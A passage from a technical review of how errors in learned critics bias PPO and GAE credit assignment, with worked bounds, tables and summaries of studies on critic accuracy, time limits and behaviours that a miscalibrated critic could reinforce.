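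A language model is different because its state includes every token so far. An early choice, such as which method to try, stays in the text and can raise or lower the critic's rating of every later state.

Even a constant error doesn't always cancel when two actions are compared. The error is zero once the episode ends, so a critic that overestimates all other states equally raises the estimated advantage of an action that continues the episode relative to one that ends it.

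### How large the distortion can get

The weights on the later errors are never negative, and over an unlimited number of steps they add up to

γ(1 − λ)(1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …) = γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

If the critic's error never exceeds some maximum, the bonus never exceeds this factor times that maximum. The bonuses of two actions can differ by up to twice that bound if the critic overestimates the value of what follows one action and underestimates the value of what follows the other.

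For γ = 1 and episodes that never end, the factor is 1 for every λ below 1. A lasting error then enters the credit in full, and raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 only increases the number of steps the error has to last to do so. This happens because, with γ = 1, the TD error is correct when the agent moves between two equally overrated states, so the credit isn't corrected until the agent leaves the overrated states.

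When an error lasts n steps and then disappears, a fraction 1 − λⁿ of it remains in the credit, again with γ = 1.

| Steps the error lasts | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% | 0 |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% | 0 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 63% | 0 |

A discount below 1 lowers the factor to 0.83 at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and to 0.50 when both are 0.99. The factor falls because each step between equally overrated states has a TD error that is too low by (1 − γ)e, so part of the correction arrives while the states are still overrated. Discounting also introduces its own bias, which this calculation leaves out because it measures error against the discounted value.

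Errors that change from state to state distort the credit much less than lasting errors do when λ is high. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the errors along a long path are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At λ = 0, the credit contains the full error of the next state. At λ = 0.95, it contains a weighted average of many errors, with a standard deviation of 0.016, which falls to 0.007 at λ = 0.99. A lasting error of 0.1 would add about 0.1 to the credit at all three settings if the path were long enough. Two critics with the same average squared error can therefore bias the policy by very different amounts, depending on whether their errors persist along a path and whether they differ between actions.

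Hu and colleagues give a bound that looks less favourable. They prove that the average credit differs from the true advantage by at most

(1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ)

times the largest critic error. This constant equals 1 plus the factor above, so at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 it is 1.83 instead of 0.83. As λ approaches 1, it falls to 1 and not to zero. Read on its own, the bound could suggest that a critic's error always gets through in full, even at λ = 1. The extra 1 comes from the term −e(sₜ), which makes the credit of an individual action wrong but cancels in the average gradient. Su and colleagues remove this term from their bound on the gradient. In their version, the bias is at most the largest critic error, times the largest possible size of ∇ log π, times a factor that is zero at λ = 1.

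Both bounds give the worst-case bias for an error of a given size. The actual bias can be far smaller, as in the task where the state keeps only the last action.

### When the wrong action wins

A critic can reverse the ranking of two actions. For example, suppose γ = 1 and the only reward is 1 for success at the end. Action A leads to a state with a true value of 0.6, which the critic estimates at 0.5. Action B leads to a state with a true value of 0.5, which the critic estimates at 0.8. The true values and the estimates stay the same through n states, and then the reward arrives.

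A is better than B by 0.1. The critic's error is −0.1 after A and +0.3 after B, a difference of −0.4. A share 1 − λⁿ of this difference remains in the credit, so the expected credit for A minus that for B is

0.1 − 0.4(1 − λⁿ) = 0.4λⁿ − 0.3

The result is negative when λⁿ is below 0.75. This happens when the reward is at least 6 steps away at λ = 0.95, or at least 29 steps away at λ = 0.99.

| Steps until the reward | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
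|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | +0.080 | +0.096 | +0.100 |
| 5 | −0.300 | +0.010 | +0.080 | +0.100 |
| 6 | −0.300 | −0.006 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| 29 | −0.300 | −0.210 | −0.001 | +0.100 |
| 100 | −0.300 | −0.298 | −0.154 | +0.100 |

The critic's rating of the state where the agent chooses doesn't appear in the formula, because changing it would raise or lower the credit of both actions by the same amount.

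The ranking flips when the error gap, multiplied by the share of the error that remains, exceeds the true gap. Here the error gap is four times the true gap, so the ranking flips if more than 25% of the error remains. If the error gap were smaller than the true gap, the critic could shrink A's lead but never reverse it. With these errors and a reward 1,000 tokens away, λ would have to be above 0.9997 to keep A ahead.

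Setting λ = 1 ranks the two actions correctly on average, but the estimates are noisy. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the returns after A and B both have a standard deviation of about 0.5. It takes roughly 200 samples of each action before the true gap of 0.1 is twice its standard error.

### When λ = 1 still leaves bias

The cancellation at λ = 1 requires each episode to run to its end. Some training systems stop collecting data after a fixed number of steps and use the critic's value of the last state in place of the missing rewards. No later TD error then corrects the critic's error in that state. If the cutoff comes k steps after the action, the lemma that Su and colleagues prove gives this last error a weight of

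γᵏλᵏ⁻¹

At λ = 1, the weight is γᵏ. If the cutoff comes 100 steps later, 37% of the error remains with γ = 0.99, and all of it remains with γ = 1.

With γ = 1, the weights on all the errors up to the cutoff add up to 1 for any λ, so changing λ only moves weight between the earlier states and the last one. In the example above, if the cutoff comes before the reward, the expected credit for A minus that for B is −0.3 for any λ, because the training data contain no outcome that could contradict the critic's predictions. Treating the cutoff as the real end of the episode removes the critic's prediction at that point, but training then ignores any reward that would have come later.

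Changing the weights on the TD errors can also break the cancellation. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, study agents whose actions have several parts, such as steering and signalling. For each part, they multiply every TD error by a weight w(s) that reflects how much that part matters in the state. Collecting the errors in their bias formula, as above, gives the critic's error m steps later a weight of

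γᵐλᵐ⁻¹[ w(sₜ₊ₘ₋₁) − λw(sₜ₊ₘ) ]

At λ = 1, this is zero only if neighbouring states have the same weight. Weights below 1 make each contribution to the bias smaller, as Flavin and Sen point out, but unequal weights also leave in errors that ordinary GAE would cancel. The bias need not outweigh the benefits. Flavin and Sen's PPO variants, which divide credit between the parts of an action, did better than the other PPO versions they tested.

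### Why the baseline term can still matter

The term −e(sₜ) cancels in an average over all actions if the policy is fixed and data is unlimited. But real training uses a limited batch, changes the policy, and then collects another batch.

Suppose two actions in a state always lead to a return of 1, and the policy chooses them equally often. An exact critic gives both a credit of zero, and the policy doesn't change. A critic that values the state at 0.5 gives both a credit of +0.5. If a batch contains six samples of the first action and four of the second, the update makes the first more likely, even though they are equally good. Another batch might do the opposite, and the average update is zero, but each update changes the policy that collects the next batch. The policy therefore drifts at random between them, and in a neural network the drift can also affect other states.

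Su and colleagues measured this kind of noise in their two-step task. At λ = 1, the critic added no bias, even though it assigned every state a value of 0.5. With batches of 64 episodes, the gradient estimate was still typically off by 0.0084, about a fifth of the true gradient. Some of that noise would remain even with an exact critic, because the outcome of an episode also depends on the other action.

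*Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) compares exact and learned critics in small environments where the agent also earns a reward for keeping its choices random. With an exact critic, the noise in the update provably shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the best one, so the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best value grows only like log(1/ε). With a learned critic, the guaranteed bound on the number of samples grows roughly like 1/ε, and it requires several critic updates for each policy update. The policy takes its advantages directly from the critic, so this result covers more than baseline error.

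Clipping causes a different problem. The proof that a baseline cancels adds up the contributions of all the actions, but PPO's clipping removes some of them. Consider a state with a common action at 90% and a rare one at 10%, both equally good, and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the critic underrates the state, both actions get positive credit. If other updates then push the rare action above 12%, clipping removes its contribution, and the credit for the common action pushes it back down. The updates from this state don't resist a fall in the rare action's probability. If the critic overrates the state, both actions get blame, and clipping makes the updates resist a fall below 8% but allow a rise to 28%. The sign of the critic's error therefore determines which changes PPO limits.

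Hu and colleagues make a related argument about group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO uses this average, an estimate of the prompt's value V(s₀), as the baseline for every token. The resulting error, V(sₜ) − V(s₀), depends only on the state. They prove that this error cancels in the plain policy gradient without a discount. They argue that it doesn't cancel in PPO's clipped objective, so the usual guarantee that each update improves the policy no longer holds, though training can still succeed.

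In the one direct measurement, critic error had little effect on clipping. Su and colleagues trained policies on an eight-step task with a slowly learning critic, a fast one and an exact one, using λ = 0.5 and 64 updates per batch. At each update, they checked whether an exact critic would have changed which samples were clipped. The clipping decision differed for 1.6% of samples with the slow critic and 0.14% with the fast one. The policy trained with the slow critic still finished with a return about 0.3% higher than the fast critic's, and fewer of its samples were clipped. Because λ was below 1, these numbers combine the effects of baseline error and errors in later states.

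Many PPO implementations also normalize the credits in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Baseline errors that vary between states increase the standard deviation, so normalization shrinks the part of the credit that reflects the true advantage. Suppose the true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, and the critic overrates half of the states by 0.5 and underrates the other half by 0.5. The standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.51. After normalization, the gap between a good action and a bad one is 0.39, instead of the 2 that an exact critic would give. The average update points in about the same direction but is about a fifth as large, while the noise from the baseline errors remains.

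## How wrong are learned critics, and do their errors correct themselves?

Learned critics can be badly wrong, and training corrects some of their errors much faster than others. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained language model critics on a fixed policy until the critics stopped improving, but their estimates of the chance of success still had a root-mean-square error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error's duration matters as much as its size, because a lasting error can push the policy the same way throughout training, while a brief one affects a few updates.

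### The corrective loop

Suppose a critic gives a state a value of 0.8 when its true value is 0.5. With λ below 1, actions that lead there get too much credit, so the policy takes them more often. Each visit gives the critic another outcome to learn from. These outcomes average 0.5, so the critic's prediction falls toward 0.5 and the extra credit shrinks. If each visit closes 1% of the remaining gap on average, the error halves after about 69 visits and falls to about 5% of its original size after 300.

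Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, use the term corrective feedback for the process in which the data an agent collects corrects the errors in its value estimates. This works well in a task with only one step, because an agent that prefers overrated actions will choose them and see their true rewards.

The loop is much weaker for underrated states. If the critic gives 0.2 to a state worth 0.5, the policy moves away from that state and the critic trains on fewer outcomes from it. If the policy reaches the state once in 1,000 episodes, the critic needs 69,000 episodes to halve its error, unless it also learns from similar states.

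Even frequent visits to a state may not correct the critic's errors there if the critic learns from its own predictions. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with Q-learning, which learns action values by bootstrapping, on a tree of seven states with rewards only at the four leaves. Every episode passes through the root but only one leaf, so the leaves get the least training. The root's targets depend on the leaf values, so training at the root copies the leaves' errors however often the agent visits it. In small test environments, errors grew for long periods in the states that the policy visited most. In a one-step task with true rewards as targets, errors in the most visited states shrank until learning converged.

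Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to actor-critic methods with bootstrapped targets, but their analysis used Q-learning, where the policy follows the value estimates more directly than it does in PPO. A PPO critic that learns from complete returns is closer to the one-step case.

### Why some errors last

A critic learns from episodes that earlier policies produced, so it lags behind a changing policy. If the policy's success rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per update and the critic closes 5% of the gap between its estimate and the true rate each time, the gap settles at about 2 percentage points.

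The lag grows in asynchronous training, where the system generates answers while it updates the model, so an answer may come from a policy several versions old. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that a critic trained on such answers converges to the old policy's values. In their measurements, the gap between the old and new policies' values was largest near the start of an answer, where the policy still has most of its choices to make. They treat this gap as a bias in the advantage, but at λ = 1 it is only a baseline error, which cancels in the plain policy gradient.

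A critic can also predict similar values for states whose true values differ. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated true values by sampling many continuations from points within a language model's answers. These values often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The researchers call this value flattening. They also found it in a maze with holes, where the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

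They suggest two causes. When every token in an answer has the final reward R as its target, the critic's average loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at token t, and v̄ is the average prediction over the answer's T tokens. The last term penalizes any variation in the predictions within the answer. The true values still minimize the expected loss over unlimited data, but a critic usually trains on each partial answer only once and has to generalize, so the penalty can flatten its predictions. The other suggested cause is that neighbouring states share almost all their text, so training on one also moves the predictions for the others. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer, its squared error fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the position. This change addresses both causes,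 so the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

Unfamiliar states cause further errors. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that a PPO critic's errors grew as a mathematical solution progressed. They suspect that the critic had memorized early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalize to the more varied later ones. The critic that Shan and colleagues tested had a mean squared error of 0.067 on problems like those in its training set and 0.131 on a different set of mathematics problems. On competition problems and science questions, its error was 0.052 and 0.058, slightly lower than on the familiar problems. These errors are hard to compare because a critic can have a low error on very hard problems by always predicting a value near zero.

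The critic's starting point can also add errors. Developers often start from a copy of the policy or from a reward model, which scores complete answers, and replace the output layer. Neither network has learned to predict how often this particular policy will succeed from a partial answer, and general ability doesn't make up for that. When Shan and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter base model for such predictions without training it for the task, its mean squared error was 0.299, while always answering 0.5 would give at most 0.25. After training for the task, the base model's error fell to 0.051, lower than GPT-5's 0.129.

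### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

Many PPO implementations build the critic's target by adding the GAE advantage to the old prediction. With γ = 1, a single reward R at the end and n steps left, this gives

target = λⁿ⁻¹R + (1 − λ)[ V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻²V̂(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁) ]

At λ = 1, the target is the outcome. At λ = 0.99, the outcome has 37% of the weight when 100 tokens remain, but only 0.004% when 1,000 remain. The rest of the target is an average of the critic's predictions, mostly for the next hundred or so tokens.

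This affects the most common measure of a critic's quality, explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(target − V̂) / Var(target)

A critic scores 1 if it predicts the target perfectly, apart from any constant offset. It scores 0 if it gives every state the same value, and below 0 if its predictions are worse than that.

A useless critic can have an explained variance of almost 1 if the target contains its own predictions. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the critic gives every token in an answer the same value. These values have a standard deviation of 0.2 across answers and are unrelated to correctness. With 1,000 tokens left and λ = 0.99, the target is almost identical to the critic's prediction, so explained variance is almost 1. Explained variance measured against the actual outcome is 1 − (0.25 + 0.04)/0.25 = −0.16.

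Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) observed this problem in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a reward of nearly 100%. With λ = 0.99 for both the policy and the critic's target, the critic's explained variance against its target quickly approached 1, but policy training stayed unstable. When they changed only the critic's target, replacing it with the observed outcome, training became more stable and converged faster.

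Errors in a bootstrapped critic can correct themselves over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the policy stays fixed, the critic overrates every state by the same amount, and it fits its new targets perfectly in each round. At λ = 0.99, the correction moves back from the end of the answer by about 100 tokens per round. For a state with 1,000 tokens left, almost all the error remains after one round, about 54% after ten and less than 1% after twenty. If the critic were trained on the outcome instead, one round would remove all of the error. In real training, the critic fits its targets only partly in each round, and the policy keeps changing.

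A similar gap had appeared in simulated robots years earlier. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested critics on held-out data. For a two-legged walker, the critic's predictions were close to its GAE-based targets but about 50% away from the true values. A value function fitted to five million samples from the current policy gave much less noisy gradients than this critic did. Even so, agents trained with a critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without any baseline. Marchesini and Amato (2023) followed up in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* by searching among randomly perturbed copies of the critic for a better fit, which improved both the value predictions and the policies' returns.

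### When TD errors are too small

Small TD errors don't show that a critic is accurate. Suppose the data contain a transition from state X to state Y with zero reward, but no transitions out of Y. If the critic values both states at 10 and γ = 1, the TD error is zero, even if the true value of both states is 0. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that the average TD error can be zero for every action in a dataset while the values are wrong by any amount.

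Overfitting can also drive TD errors to zero. Suppose a critic memorizes a batch and predicts 1 at every token of a correct answer and 0 at every token of a wrong one. Every TD error is then zero, including the last, so no action gets any credit at any λ. Explained variance on that batch is 1, the maximum.

Schulman and colleagues warned of this extreme case. They updated the policy before the critic, and they also limited how far each update could move the critic's predictions so that it wouldn't fit the latest batch too closely. The average squared change in the predictions, divided by twice the old critic's mean squared error, had to stay below a fixed threshold.

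### What explained variance leaves out

Measuring explained variance against real outcomes, on data that the critic hasn't trained on, avoids both problems. At λ = 1, the advantage estimate is the outcome minus the critic's prediction, so explained variance measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the credit, as *Le Critique* (2026) points out. By this measure, critics improve during training. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained language models to use tools, explained variance on new data rose from 0.52 to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

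A high explained variance may only mean that the critic distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 throughout each answer has an explained variance of 0.81. But its predictions never change within an answer, so they contain no information about which steps helped. Li and colleagues saw a real critic move in this direction during PPO training. It became better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each answer.

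A low explained variance can be just as misleading. If a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem, even an exact critic has an explained variance of zero at the start of an answer. The end of the answer is a fairer test, because by then the text largely determines the outcome. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared an ordinary critic with one that received information hidden from the policy. At the last token, explained variance was 0.53 for the ordinary critic and 0.97 for the one with the extra information, so the ordinary critic often failed to predict whether a finished answer was right. Yet the policies trained with the two critics differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in accuracy on the main validation set.

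Very poor critics seem to do more harm. *EVPO* (2026) found that training the critic before the policy made learning faster and more stable in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *EasyPPO* (2026), the explained variance of PPO's critic sometimes fell far below zero on a task that involved searching for information. But in the same experiments, a PPO variant's explained variance stayed positive while its task performance declined, so explained variance alone isn't enough to tell whether training is going well.

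### Telling a good step from a bad one

Critic errors bias the average gradient only when they differ between the available actions, so testing how well a critic ranks possible next steps is more informative than measuring its average error.

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran such a test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. They estimated the true value after each reasoning step from 256 sampled continuations. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that were almost certain to fail, and low values to ones that were almost certain to succeed. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the estimated true value rose to only 65% during training. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.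 The steps differed enough to rank, because the researchers could identify the best one far more reliably using estimates from a few sampled continuations. The critic's explained variance in these experiments was between 0.7 and 0.9.

Shan and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026. They compared an ordinary critic with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10.

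| Possible next steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Both critics did better than chance, but even the generative critic missed the best of eight steps two times out of three.

Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds per size. The average error was about the same at every size, but it varied sharply between seeds. The policy was frozen and the targets were real outcomes, so neither lag nor self-referring targets can explain these errors. They suggest that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation because it must produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. If two classes of computational problems differ, as most researchers believe, some value functions need more sequential steps than any network of fixed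 depth can perform. This theoretical result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish that the values of partial mathematics solutions are that hard to compute.

The generative critic's error did fall as the critic got larger. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward to help it keep up with the policy, which reduced its mean squared error from 0.058 to 0.051. Policies trained with it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Training with it took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

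### What theory guarantees about tracking

Su and colleagues prove limits on how far a PPO critic can fall behind its policy. They define the tracking error as

Δ = ‖w − w*(θ)‖²

where w is the critic's parameters and w*(θ) is the best critic parameters for the current policy θ. Critic errors can bias the policy's updates, and each policy update moves w*(θ), which creates new critic errors. A coupling coefficient ρ measures the strength of this loop:

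ρ = c · C² · (η/β)²

Here η and β are the step sizes of the policy and the critic, and c combines constants such as how quickly the best critic changes with the policy. C is the total weight that GAE gives to the critic's errors in later states. If ρ is below 1, the theorem bounds both the average tracking error and the average squared policy gradient, which is zero when the policy has stopped improving. Both bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − ρ), which grows from 2 at ρ = 0.5 to 10 at ρ = 0.9. At λ = 1, C is zero and so is ρ, but the critic can still lag behind the policy.

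With fixed settings, the bounds level off above zero because of sampling noise, reused data and clipping. They approach zero only if the step sizes shrink and the batches grow, with the policy's step size shrinking faster than the critic's. Under the paper's schedule, both bounds fall in proportion to T^(−2/5) after T updates, so reducing them tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates.

The theorem assumes that the critic learns from complete returns, not from targets built from its own estimates. It also assumes that the network can represent the true values exactly, that its loss is well-behaved near the best solution, and that this solution changes smoothly with the policy. Every action must keep some minimum probability, and the policy must stay close to the one that collected the batch. The proof therefore covers lag and sampling noise, but its assumptions exclude several other causes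 of lasting error. The errors Shan and colleagues measured on a frozen policy suggest that ordinary language model critics don't reach the exact values the theorem assumes. The condition on ρ is sufficient but not necessary, so training can succeed when ρ is above 1.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory*, analyse a simpler critic that need not be able to represent the true values. It is a linear function of fixed features, and the method solves for new parameters after each stretch of T steps. The advantages use real rewards up to the end of the stretch and the previous critic's prediction from there on. The baseline part of the critic's error cancels on average, and the error in the final prediction has an average weight of

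γ(1 − γᵀ) / [(1 − γ)T]

At γ = 0.99, this is 0.63 for stretches of 100 steps and 0.10 for stretches of 1,000. So even a permanent critic error can have little effect on the average gradient if the method bootstraps rarely enough.

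## What behaviours would a miscalibrated critic reliably reinforce?

With λ below 1, a miscalibrated critic can lead an agent to prolong or cut short its episodes, stay in overrated states, avoid underrated ones and produce signs of success that don't cause success. These behaviours follow from the bonus derived above, which is in effect an extra reward of γ(1 − λ)e(s′) for entering a state s′. If an action leads to n states that the critic overrates by c, and the critic has no error afterwards, the action gains (1 − λⁿ)c in average credit at γ = 1.

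Few experiments test these predictions directly in PPO. Most of the evidence comes from studies of errors that should have similar effects, such as a wrong value at a time limit or a biased reward.

| Behaviour | Critic error that would reinforce it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonging an episode | Overrates all unfinished states | Similar behaviour under biased rewards |
| Ending an episode early | Underrates all unfinished states | Similar behaviour under biased rewards |
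| Seeking and staying in particular states | Overrates those states | Observed with Q-learning in a small grid |
| Avoiding unfamiliar states | Underrates states outside its training data | Related effects in other algorithms |
| Producing signs of success | Rates states by the signs, not the causes | Prediction, with one partial analogue |
| Revealing success early or hiding failure | Predictions change long after the outcome is settled | Prediction only |

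### Prolonging or ending an episode

The critic's error is zero once an episode ends. If it overrates every unfinished state by c, continuing through 20 more states gains 0.64c relative to ending the episode immediately, at λ = 0.95. If it underrates those states by c, ending the episode gains 0.64c relative to continuing.

Suppose an agent can stop now for a reward of 0.5 or continue through 20 more states to a certain reward of 1. An untrained critic that predicts zero everywhere underrates each of those states by 1. Continuing then gets a credit of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, less than the 0.5 for stopping, so training favours stopping.

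A pessimistic critic doesn't always reverse the choice between continuing and stopping. If the agent earns 1 per step for as long as it continues, continuing is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. With a critic that predicts zero and λ = 0.95, continuing gets a credit of about 17, which is far too low but still higher than the zero for stopping.

An optimistic critic favours longer paths most strongly near a possible ending. If one action leads to m more states and another to a larger number n, the critic favours the longer path by (λᵐ − λⁿ)c, where c is the amount by which it overestimates each state's value. With λ = 0.95, this is 0.23c for 20 states against 40, but only 0.006c for 100 against 200. An optimistic critic would therefore do more to make an agent put off finishing than to make it choose a long route at the start.

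Ordinary training can produce the necessary errors. A critic that lags behind an improving policy is slightly pessimistic. The lag of 2 percentage points calculated earlier would favour stopping over continuing for 20 more steps by about 0.013, which matters only if continuing has almost no benefit. A badly initialized critic can have a much larger error, which may be one reason some language models have shortened their answers during PPO training.

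### Wrong values at time limits

Many simulated tasks stop after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can restart from a new position. If the real aim is to keep going indefinitely, treating the time limit as a true ending introduces a known error, because it sets the last state's value to zero.

The error also affects the critic's training. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and never falls. At γ = 0.99, every state is worth 100. With a limit of 300 steps and no information about the time, a critic trained on the observed returns would predict their average, about 69, and so underrate every state by about 31. At λ = 0.95, falling would still be penalized, but for actions far from the limit, the credit gap between staying upright and falling would shrink by about a quarter, from 100 to about 74.

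In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) compared PPO with and without this error. Their corrected version used the critic's value of the last state when time ran out, and zero only when the task had ended. They trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of at most 300 steps, with ten random seeds, and tested them for up to a million steps. The corrected version did significantly better on both. Even with training episodes of only 200 steps, it produced a hopper that kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

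The difference was also large in a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that the same correction significantly improved results, especially on two simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

These results show that wrong values at the end of an episode can damage a policy, and the direction of the effect fits the prediction. But the correction changes the critic's training targets as well as the credit, and the comparison measured overall performance, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from too little blame for falling.

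Pardo and colleagues also studied tasks in which the time limit is real and rewards after it don't count. When they gave the hopper's policy and critic the remaining time, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, since falling then lost it no reward. Without that information, and with γ = 1, it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying alive. The hopper seems to be prolonging its episode, but a critic error need not be the cause, because the task directly rewards survival.

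In a pole-balancing experiment, a critic that received the time as an input learned that the remaining reward shrinks as the time limit approaches. A critic without that input learned a constant value, so it overestimated the value of states near the limit, where little reward remained. Its error depended on the time, which it couldn't observe.

### Biased rewards and episode length

Some imitation learning methods make the same kind of mistake in the reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. A common formula makes every reward positive, while the state after the episode gets zero, so the agent can earn more by delaying the end of the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*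 (2020) calls this survival bias.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second, then to the goal. The rewards for these moves are 0.30 and 0.48, and the reward for moving back from the second state to the first is almost zero. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.77. Going back to the first state once before continuing to the goal raises the return to 1.06, so an agent trained on these rewards would learn to loop.

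Their experiments found effects in both directions:

- **A task that rewards survival.** They gave the hopper a constant positive reward from an untrained discriminator. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any expert data.
- **A task that rewards speed.** With the positive reward, a simulated robot arm failed completely to learn to reach a block quickly, despite 600 expert demonstrations. It learned the task when the method also learned a reward for the state after the episode ends.
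- **Negative rewards.** Another reward formula tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily spot the agent's actions. Agents then commonly ended their episodes early to avoid further penalties.

A critic error would push behaviour in the same directions as a reward error, but its effect is limited. At γ = 1, an extra reward of b per step adds nb over n steps, while a critic that overrates every unfinished state by c adds at most c, however long the episode becomes. If b = 0.05c and λ = 0.95, the two biases are equal for one extra step, but over 100 extra steps the reward error adds 5c and the critic error adds 0.99c. Training can also correct the critic error, but not the reward error, because an accurate critic would predict the biased reward.

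### Seeking and staying in overrated states

An action taken inside an overrated region gains (1 − λⁿ)c if it leads to n more overrated states, but gets no bonus if it leads out of the region, just as if the episode had ended. The agent therefore gets extra credit both for entering the region and for staying there.

Suppose staying costs 0.01 per step, γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and the critic overestimates the region's value by 0.5. Staying one more step before leaving gains 0.025 in credit and costs 0.01, so it looks better than leaving at once. The same comparison holds at the next step. If the critic's predictions don't change, the agent will keep delaying, and longer delays will lower the region's true value and so increase the critic's error. In general, one more step looks worthwhile only if the error is more than 1/(1 − λ) times the cost per step, which is 20 times here.

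This requires the critic to rate one group of states too high relative to the other states the agent could reach. Pardo and colleagues found such a case in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying still gave 0, and episodes ended after three steps. They used Q-learning, and the agent's input did not include the time remaining.

The values of cells next to the larger goal settled at 49. By their formula, a cell two moves away gets

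⅔(−1 + 0.99 × 49) + ⅓(−1) ≈ 31

because two thirds of the visits to that cell happen with enough time left to bootstrap from the next one. With one step left, however, the goal is out of reach, and the best the agent can do is stay still and get zero. The learned values still led it towards the nearest goal, at a cost of 1 per move. Pardo and colleagues point out that methods using complete returns don't have this leakage of value to unreachable states, as the formula predicts for λ = 1. Complete returns alone wouldn't teach the agent to adapt to the remaining time, however.

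*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes a more severe version in methods that learn action values. Choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select estimates that are too high, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. As errors accumulate, even very bad states can get a high value. PPO's critic predicts the average result of the current policy and doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it lacks this source of overestimation. But the paper adds that even unbiased estimates can be too high in some regions by chance and mislead the policy there. This can happen with any critic, including PPO's.

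### Avoiding underrated and unfamiliar states

The policy moves away from states that the critic underrates, so the critic's errors about those states tend to last. Unfamiliar states are likely examples if the critic's predictions for them are too low.

Neural networks usually start with outputs near zero. If all rewards are positive, these initial values are too low, as Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out for Q-learning in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*. If all rewards are negative, the initial values are too high. They warn that setting high initial values isn't enough to keep a network's predictions high for new states, because training on familiar states also changes those predictions. Whether an agent avoids or seeks unfamiliar states therefore depends on how its critic generalizes.

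*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identifies "pessimistic underexploration" in algorithms that deliberately use low estimates of action values to avoid overestimation. An actor that greedily follows these estimates avoids actions it has little information about.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) came closer to inserting a known error. Adding a constant b to every reward shifts all values by b/(1 − γ) in a task that never ends. A value network initialized near zero therefore starts out too pessimistic if b is positive and too optimistic if b is negative. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward has the same effect as starting all values 50 points higher.

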